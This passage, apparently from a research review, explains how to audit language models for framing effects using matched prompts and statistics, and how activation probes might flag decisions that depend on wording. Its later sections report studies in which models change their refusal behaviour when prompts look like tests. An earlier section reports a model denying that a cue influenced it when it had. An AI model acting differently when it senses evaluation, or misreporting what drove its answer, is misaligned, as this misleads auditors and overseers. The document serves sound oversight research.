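The order of the options should vary at random. If "approve" always comes first, a model biased toward the first option may approve under both wordings, which hides a framing effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) went further and ran every comparison equally often in both orders.

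Each prompt should run many times, always in a new session. If a model approves an application half the time under either wording, one run of each prompt will give different answers half the time, even though the wording has no effect. If the approval rate is 97 per cent, the answers will still differ in about 6 per cent of cases (2 × 0.97 × 0.03).

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this *prediction noise* and separates it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of test questions. More runs reduce only prediction noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that the problems are the same, a difference in accuracy has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between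 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing two wordings of one decision.

Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested three models at this setting and found that repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for gain and loss wordings of the same probability.

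The model should also be free to answer "uncertain", and the audit should count that as a separate decision. Across all seven models in that study, switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases, but changed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 per cent. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", so an auditor who counted only complete reversals would have missed them. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,982 were towards "no" when the wording switched from gain to loss, either from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

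When a provider reveals token probabilities, the auditor should save them, since they can shift a lot even when the model's choice stays the same, as they did in Jev. Some providers don't reveal them. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades replies by its token probabilities, but for GPT-5, the second grader, the researchers had to rely on written output. Without probabilities, the auditor can use the share of runs that give each answer as a rougher measure.

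Asking the model whether the wording influenced it is not a reliable check. Blandfort and colleagues added cues to moral choices, such as a user's stated preference for saving one group, and then asked some of the models about them. Some cues significantly shifted the choices in the direction opposite to the one intended. In 78 per cent of those cases, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

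The test should include the system prompt that the deployed model uses, and the auditor should repeat the test whenever that prompt or the model changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the deployment context produced a significant shift in 37 per cent of the comparisons between decisions, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. Providers can update a hosted model without telling its users, which is a reason to record the exact version and rerun the test on a schedule. Anthropic has reported a paired test of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Each pair contains requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, so the pairs are not strictly matched, but reusing the method makes successive models easier to compare.

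### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a bank audits a model that helps to assess loans. All the numbers here are invented. The bank writes 400 matched pairs, which give the applicants' record as a repayment rate in one version and a default rate in the other. It takes the model's majority answer over several runs of each prompt. The decision differs between the two versions in 72 pairs, a flip rate of 18 per cent. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

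√(0.18 × 0.82/400) = 0.019, or about 1.9 points.

The bank then compares two wordings of the same frame, using the same number of runs, and the decision differs in 24 of 400 cases. The noise floor is therefore 6 per cent, and the flip rate exceeds it by 12 points. The number of runs has to match because a majority over many runs varies less than a single answer. A noise floor from single runs would be too high to compare with a flip rate from majorities, and could hide a real effect.

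The noise floor is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two rates are independent, the excess has a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.2²), or about 2.3 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16 points.

The bank also needs to know which way the decisions changed. Suppose 60 of the 72 flips follow the frame, with approval under the repayment wording and refusal under the default wording, and 12 go the other way. If the frame had no directional effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

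*z* = (60 − 12)/√72 = 5.7.

Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so the shift is clearly directional. The two results are also consistent. If noise accounts for 24 flips and splits them evenly, 12 go each way, and the other 48 all follow the frame.

A split of 38 to 34 would give a *z* of only 0.5. The flip rate would still be 12 points above the noise floor, so the change of wording would be altering some decisions, but not in a predictable direction. That would not be a framing effect, though the distinction would matter little to applicants.

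The direction has to come from the frame. Taking it from the model's first answer was the difficulty with FRAGILE. The check also shouldn't assume that a frame works as intended, since 17.7 per cent of the significant effects in Blandfort and colleagues' work on moral choices went against the cue.

The calculation understates the uncertainty if the pairs resemble one another. Suppose the 400 pairs are really 40 cases with 10 slightly different sets of figures each. If *m* is the number of pairs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the standard error of the flip rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 points. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* accounts for this by resampling whole scenarios, with all their versions, to calculate its intervals.

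### Thresholds and the cost of repetition

The auditor should decide how large a gap between frames is too large before seeing the results. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* set its rule after 360 of its 11,519 runs. It calls a model "swayed" if the gap is at least 10 points and its 95 per cent interval excludes zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lies less than 10 points from zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The bank's model would count as swayed, because the frame shifts approvals by a net 48 in 400, or 12 points.

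The third label prevents a model from passing just because the test was too small to find a problem. Suppose the true flip rate equals the noise floor of 6 per cent. With 400 pairs, the interval around the excess would extend about 3.3 points either way, so an estimate near zero would rule out an excess of 5 points. With 100 pairs, the interval would extend about 6.6 points either way, so the same estimate would not rule it out. Even zero flips in 400 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.75 per cent, which would mean 7,500 changed decisions in a million.

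The 10-point limit is a judgement. Of the study's 24 combinations of model and amount of information, none fell within 5 points, 2 fell within 10, and 6 fell within 15. A limit that is reasonable for film recommendations may be far too loose for triage. The bank should also set a limit for each kind of decision, because an overall flip rate of 18 per cent could combine a rate near zero for car loans with a much higher rate for mortgages.

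Testing 400 pairs with two frames, three wordings of each frame and ten runs per prompt requires 24,000 calls to the model. An evaluator can reduce the number of calls by running the full set when the model changes and a fixed subset after small edits to the system prompt, but the subset will detect only large shifts.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 kinds of decision at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To address this, Blandfort and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Among cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a cue, they measured the share in which it yielded more to a cue in one direction than in the other. On one benchmark,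 the correction reduced that share from 39.3 to 28.6 per cent.

The pairs also become less reliable with reuse, though this is harder to notice. Someone who adjusts the system prompt until the model passes has tuned the prompt to those particular pairs, so the final score will be too favourable. The auditor can set some pairs aside and use them only for the final check.

### "Should" and "should not"

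In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) built an audit around negation. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked whether each model agreed with a proposed decision. In one dilemma, a man can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could rob a business where he has done a repair. Each dilemma had four versions of the proposal, and each model answered each version 30 times.

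A model seems to favour the robbery whether it agrees that he should rob the store or disagrees that he should not. *Logical Polarity Normalization* therefore converts each answer into a 1 if it endorses the act and a 0 if it rejects it, so "Agree" becomes 1 for the two positive versions and 0 for the two negative ones. The *Syntactic Variation Index* (SVI) is the highest endorsement rate among the four versions minus the lowest. A model whose endorsement rates range from 20 to 70 per cent across the four versions scores 0.5.

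The mean SVI over 39,975 valid decisions was 0.52. It was 0.81 for small open models and 0.36 for both American and Chinese commercial models. The table gives the average percentage endorsement over all the dilemmas, with the robbery as an example of each version.

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| He should not rob the store | 80 | 40 | 27 |
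| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 97 | 61 | 49 |

Elkins and Chun suggest that the open models respond to "rob the store" and overlook the word "not". The figures only partly fit this. Converted back into plain answers, they show that these models agreed with the four proposals 29, 20, 46 and 3 per cent of the time. If the models had simply overlooked "not", they should have agreed with the last proposal about as often as with the third. A general tendency to answer "disagree" explains more of the pattern, and a model that disagreed with everything would have an SVI of 1. Unlike Huang's formula, the SVI does not separate this tendency from the model's stance.

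The four versions are also not logically equivalent. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required would disagree both that the man should rob the store and that he should not. This position is coherent, but the normalization counts it as a complete reversal. The last proposal also invites disagreement because it states that a father should not save his daughter.

Because the SVI takes the largest gap among four rates, noise pushes it up. A model with no framing effect that endorsed the act half the time would score about 0.19 on average with 30 answers per version, just under Elkins and Chun's limit of 0.2 for "robust". This effect is too small to explain a mean of 0.52, but it matters for models near the limit. When they tested for noise, they found significant differences between versions in 61.9 per cent of model-dilemma combinations. They did not include paraphrases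 within each version.

They attribute the difference between open and commercial models to investment in alignment, the effort developers put into training a model to behave as intended. They did not measure that investment, and the open models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so size could explain much of the gap. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 1.00 on the same test, so whatever the index measures is not common to all language models.

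Elkins and Chun recommend an SVI below 0.2 for models that act without supervision and below 0.5 for models whose decisions a person reviews. The second limit is loose, because it would allow endorsement to rise from 30 to 79 per cent when the wording changes. A more useful recommendation is to ask the model each live question in both forms and send any disagreement to a person. This doubles the number of calls, but it can catch an individual decision that a periodic audit would miss.

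### Measuring stereotypes in two frames

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied whether wording changes how biased a model appears. They define *framing disparity* as

FD = bias under positive framing − bias under negative framing.

One of the three tests, BBQ, has questions about people from different social groups where the right answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't give enough information to answer. The bias score is positive when the model's answers tend to follow stereotypes and negative when they tend to go against them. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 under positive framing and 28.1 under negative framing, a disparity of −41.4. A test with only positively framed questions would have missed the stereotyping.

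Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias on BBQ was about twice as large under negative framing. On a set of requests that invite harmful stereotypes, all eight models instead gave more harmful replies under positive framing. An auditor therefore needs to test both frames, because neither is always worse.

The disparity has two weaknesses as an audit measure. Because it compares averages, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. It is also zero for a model that is equally prejudiced under both framings. A flip rate would fix the first problem but not the second, so Lim and colleagues also report the bias scores. Their pairs are looser than matched pairs. They treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

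The remedy, DeFrame, calls the model four times. The model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. On BBQ, this reduced the average disparity by 92 per cent and the average bias by 93 per cent. These results cover only questions where "unknown" is correct, so a remedy that made the model answer "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score.

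It is also unclear how much the opposite frame contributes. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers without the opposite frame, the size of the disparity fell from 12.3 to 2.1 on disability and from 6.0 to 1.0 on race. The complete method reduced it to 0.2 on disability but only to 0.8 on race, the same race figure as with the guideline alone.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested a simpler remedy, which states both probabilities in every prompt, such as a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of failure. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as when a prompt is repeated unchanged. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced the share only to 22.8 per cent. The first result is unsurprising because stating both probabilities removes most of the difference between the two prompts. The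 remedy is still practical where software can find the figures in a user's message and restate them, but it would not help with frames that don't involve numbers.

### What paired prompts miss

An audit covers only the framings that someone thought to write. People may describe the same loan application in an angry message, a translated letter or a list of half-sentences. A low flip rate on pairs that swap repayment rates for default rates is weak evidence of how the model handles these. The auditor can take real requests from the system's records, with permission and without personal details, and write a version of each with the opposite framing. This brings the pairs closer to what users type, but new kinds of requests can still appear after the test. A model may also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test.

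Long conversations are harder to cover. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* sent every prompt separately and left longer exchanges for later work, and Elkins and Chun also used single prompts. An audit of isolated questions would have missed the reversal in Gemma's answers after the chakra conversation. An auditor could add each pair to the end of several recorded conversations, but this would multiply the number of calls and still leave most possible conversations untested.

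Paired prompts also can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that refuses every loan. Both of those studies acknowledge that consistent advice can still be bad. The bank can catch the simplest failures by including applications with known right answers, both approvals and refusals, and reporting accuracy next to the flip rate. That check isn't available where experts disagree about the right answer, as in most of Elkins and Chun's dilemmas.

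## Reading framing effects from internal activations

A bank can use a paired audit to measure how often its model's decisions depend on wording, but a live application arrives in only one wording. Checking every application in both forms would at least double the number of model calls. An activation monitor might avoid most of this extra computation. It is a classifier that uses activations the model already computes to flag answers that are likely to depend on phrasing. This requires access to the activations, so it is mainly an option for providers and people who run open models themselves.

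### From contrast pairs to a warning

The simplest monitors start from contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ in one property and otherwise match. Let *h*(*x*) be the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token for prompt *x*. If *x*⁺ has the property and *x*⁻ lacks it, the monitor's direction and score are

*v* = average of [*h*(*x*⁺) − *h*(*x*⁻)] over the pairs, and *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*.

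A new prompt gets a high score if its activations lie towards the *x*⁺ end of the direction. The monitor gives a warning when *s* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Some developers fit a logistic regression or a small neural network instead of taking the average difference, but they still need labelled examples and a threshold.

The choice of label matters more than the choice of classifier. A monitor trained to distinguish gain wording from loss wording detects only the wording, which a list of words could do as well. To predict whether the wording changes the decision, the developer has to run the model on both versions of each training prompt and label the pair by whether the answers differ.

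The right threshold depends on how often the wording decides the answer. Suppose it does so in 50 of 1,000 live prompts, and the monitor correctly classifies 80 per cent of those prompts and 80 per cent of the rest. It catches 40 of the 50 but also flags 190 of the other 950, so only 17 per cent of its 230 warnings are right. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

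Google has deployed monitors of this general type to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. They also found that a change in prompt length can make a monitor fail badly. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7 per cent of short attack prompts but 99.1 per cent of attacks placed in very long ones, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that takes the highest score over any run of ten tokens missed 8.6 per cent of the short attacks and 3.0 per cent of the long ones. Averaging could also dilute the signal from a framing phrase in a long document.

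A monitor's developer has to leave at least one whole type of framing out of training and test on that. If the test prompts are new but use the same framings as the training prompts, the monitor may pass because it has learned to recognise a stock phrase. It would then fail when a user expressed the same frame differently.

### An audit of mental-health conversations

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, ran such a test on seven small open models. They wrote 653 descriptions of mild, ambiguous distress, each in a base version and five framed versions. The *documentation* version is written as a clinical note, and the *institutional* version is set in a support service. The *epistemic* version is worded as a request for understanding, the *liability* version stresses possible consequences,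 and the *role* version presents the user as someone seeking informed guidance.

The researchers sorted the replies into restrained ones, which offer support without reading much into the message, and interpretive ones, which infer psychological meaning the user has not stated. Documentation framing had the largest effect. In Gemma-9B, 35 per cent of replies were interpretive for the base version, 96 per cent under documentation framing and 31 per cent under institutional framing. The main text gives 63 per cent for documentation framing in the same model, perhaps because it reports the increase rather than the rate.

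Some of these changes are reasonable responses to different requests. One base prompt comes from a person who feels "emotionally unsettled". Its documentation version begins "Patient reports", which suggests that a professional is writing and may want an interpretation. The liability version adds a worry about relationships and daily functioning. Because the prompts are not strictly matched, the 61-point rise in Gemma-9B overstates how much the model responds to irrelevant wording.

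Bedoui and colleagues then trained a probe at each layer to predict whether a reply was restrained or interpretive. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score 0.5 even if nearly all the replies were interpretive. When trained on five versions and tested on the sixth, the probes scored about 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.52. A breakdown by depth gives only 0.52 to 0.69, so the higher range may come from the best-scoring layers.

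A much simpler classifier scored 0.89 to 0.94. It used only the words and word pairs in the prompt, giving more weight to those that are rare in other prompts. If Gemma-9B gives an interpretive reply to 96 per cent of clinical notes, a classifier that detects "Patient reports" can predict the reply without using Gemma-9B's activations. A high probe score could come from the same shortcut, since the activations also contain information about the words. For framings that the developer already knows, the word-based classifier would be a better monitor and need less computation.

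However, the two ranges come from different tests. The word-based classifier was trained on every framing, and Bedoui and colleagues do not report its score on an unseen one. If that score fell to 0.5, the activations would contain useful information that the words alone do not, but if it stayed at 0.8, the probe would add nothing. They also do not mention leaving scenarios out of training for the unseen-framing test, so the probe may have recognised a scenario that tends to get interpretive replies in any wording.

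The probe could not have detected an interpretive reply in advance either, because it read the activations at the last token of the finished reply, when anyone could tell whether the reply was interpretive by reading it. The label describes the style of one reply, so even a perfect probe would not show whether different wording would have gotten the same person a different reply.

### Predicting whether the answer would have changed

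Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, used a label much closer to what a framing monitor needs. They asked four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, once with a user's hint and once without. When a model gave the hinted answer, they labelled whether it had answered differently without the hint. They then trained a monitor to predict this label from only the conversation with the hint, so the paired runs were needed only to create the labels.

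Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the model had answered and could use the model's activations from the whole conversation. Oldfield and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The monitors scored 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for asking the models themselves, without training.

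Much of this success did not require the original activations. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers scored 0.92 to 0.96 with no trained monitor, presumably because a model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer would often have chosen the other one without the hint. Monitors trained on a replay of the same conversation in a different format scored within 0.014 of those trained on the original activations.

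The answer gap was much less reliable in the cases most relevant to framing, where paraphrasing the question changed the model's answer without the hint. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower in these cases than in the others. The monitors trained on original activations also did worse on these cases, but they had the highest average score in every model. This is the best evidence that activations could help identify an answer that depends on wording. However, the experiment used two possible answers and no written reasoning, and its hints are easier to spot than a choice between a repayment rate and a default rate.

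### Wording that suggests a test

Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. A prompt can indicate a test by saying so, by using an exam-like format, or by describing a situation that seems staged. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Whether a prompt is a test usually doesn't change the right answer, so a difference in behaviour between test-like and ordinary wording would be a framing effect, and it would also make audits misleading.

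In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, as in the formula above. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one indicated real use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other indicated a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator").

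They then applied the direction to prompts from four datasets. WildChat contains real chatbot conversations, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. MASK prompts pressure a model to say something false. They used the first three datasets to set a threshold, then measured performance on 100 MASK prompts and 100 new WildChat prompts, repeating the test with ten samples. At the best layer, the direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model, while that of random directions stayed near 0.5.

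The direction separates MASK from WildChat, but it may not detect testing, because the two datasets also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that such differences are unlikely to dominate because the 16 pairs used to construct the direction hold style and content fixed. That controls only how the direction was constructed, and WildChat prompts could still lie at one end of it for some other reason. In Nemotron, the largest model, averaging the score over the prompt's tokens revealed a reversed separation in the middle layers. A monitor calibrated on the mathematics and misconception questions would have tended to label MASK prompts as real use and WildChat prompts as tests.

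In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) directly tested the influence of format in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained in the usual way learned to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

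| Prompts | Usual training | Format varied within both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to detect a format. Training a second probe with both formats in both groups largely fixed the errors, but this probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the text instead, because all the conversational test items came from one dataset and a single model had rewritten the real requests.

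The direction a probe finds also depends on the exact wording of the contrast pairs. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting real use, keeping the tasks identical. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different combinations. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more aware of testing than smaller ones under some combinations and less aware under others. Noël estimates that comparing models fairly would take about nine or ten combinations, and perhaps far more. A classifier that counted words scored 0.993 on the standard test set for such probes, so a good score there is weak evidence that a probe detects more than surface features.

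### Recognition, mention and behaviour

Models' replies rarely show awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model, and another language model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed such awareness. At least 93.9 per cent of every model's replies got 0. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted the rating, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted the rating at least as well as the probe did.

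The low correlation is not very surprising, because nearly all the ratings were the same, which left little variation to predict. All the prompts also came from a benchmark, so the comparison left out the contrast between tests and real use that the probe was built to detect. The ratings also depended on the instructions to the rater. With a looser 0-to-100 scale, 57 to 67 per cent of replies from the post-trained Olmo models scored above zero, compared with 3 to 6 per cent on the original scale. Heidari and colleagues read 80 replies that scored 0 on the original scale and at least 75 on the looser one, and only four of them explicitly referred to a test.

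Steering gives better evidence of a connection. Pushing activations towards the test end of the direction raised the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models, and the results for the fourth were irregular. Some pushes were as large as the activations themselves, and large pushes could produce empty or degraded replies. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changed how the models did the task, for example by making them refuse more often.

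Other studies suggest that test framing can change how often models refuse requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a cue suggesting a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and of harmless ones by 3.9, averaged over four models and six languages. Refusals rose even when the cue omitted the words "test" and "evaluation". But *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study with paraphrase controls, found that test framing produced more refusals than real-use framing in only one of the model families it compared, OLMo-3-Instruct. The pretrained version of that model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that post-training influences the direction of the effect.

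The kind of test may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Inserting such descriptions into its reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. A monitor that detects only whether the model thinks it is being tested would not distinguish the two kinds, so it could not predict whether compliance will rise or fall.

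*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports preliminary results from 32,170 replies. Six models refused prompts labelled as evaluations 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than prompts labelled as real use. The prompts were already labelled, so the two groups may also differ in topic or format, which could explain the gap. Announcing an evaluation raised refusals in one model, lowered them in another and had no clear effect in the other four. Mentions of testing in a model's reasoning at first seemed to explain some of the change in refusals, but that result disappeared in a planned replication. The report is a draft and contains no analysis of activations.

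These results are a reason to make audit prompts resemble ordinary use. If both versions of a matched pair look like exam questions, the model may apply rules more carefully to both than it would for a customer, and the audit would underestimate the flip rate. The auditor should also avoid answer formats that real users never see. A simple check is to train a word-based classifier to distinguish audit prompts from real requests. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the model probably can too.

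### Combining an audit with a monitor

An answer-based audit and an activation monitor could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The audit would first measure how much more the probability of each decision changes between the two versions of a pair than between paraphrases. These measurements would serve as the monitor's labels.

The developer would then train the monitor on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply, and test it on framings and cases absent from training. The monitor should outperform a classifier that uses only the prompt's words. Where the answer is a simple choice, it should also outperform a prediction based on the gap between the answers' probabilities. If either simpler method does as well, the developer should use that instead.

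In live use, a warning would trigger a paired check, and any disagreement would go to a person. With the figures from the earlier example, the system would check 230 of every 1,000 prompts instead of all of them. It should also check a random sample of the other 770 so that the developer can learn what the monitor misses. A 5 per cent sample, about 39 prompts, would contain only 0.5 missed cases on average, so the developer would have to pool results from many thousands of prompts.

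Monitors need separate calibration for long conversations because the direction that marks an answer as factual can reverse partway through. An audit that places matched pairs at the end of recorded conversations could also supply a threshold for each conversation length. During a live conversation, software could add a few pairs with known results to a private copy and check whether the monitor still ranks them correctly. If it ranked them backwards, the system could ignore the monitor and rely on paired checks. This would be expensive for very long inputs, since Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

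The developer would also have to recalibrate when the users or the model change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that probes can get worse on new kinds of data even if the model stays the same. This does not always happen. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for one kind of mistake, in which a model mixes up items in its prompt. When the vocabulary or the surrounding text changed, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested.

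Parts of this system have some support. Oldfield and colleagues showed that labels from paired runs can train a monitor that works on a single conversation. Kramár and colleagues showed that probes can run in a commercial product and pass uncertain cases to a larger model. But neither study tested equivalent descriptions of the same facts, such as repayment and default rates. It is also unknown whether a monitor that reads only the prompt could predict a framing effect before the reply, or whether it would beat a word-based classifier on an unseen framing. Nor is it known whether a few test pairs would reveal a reversal in time.
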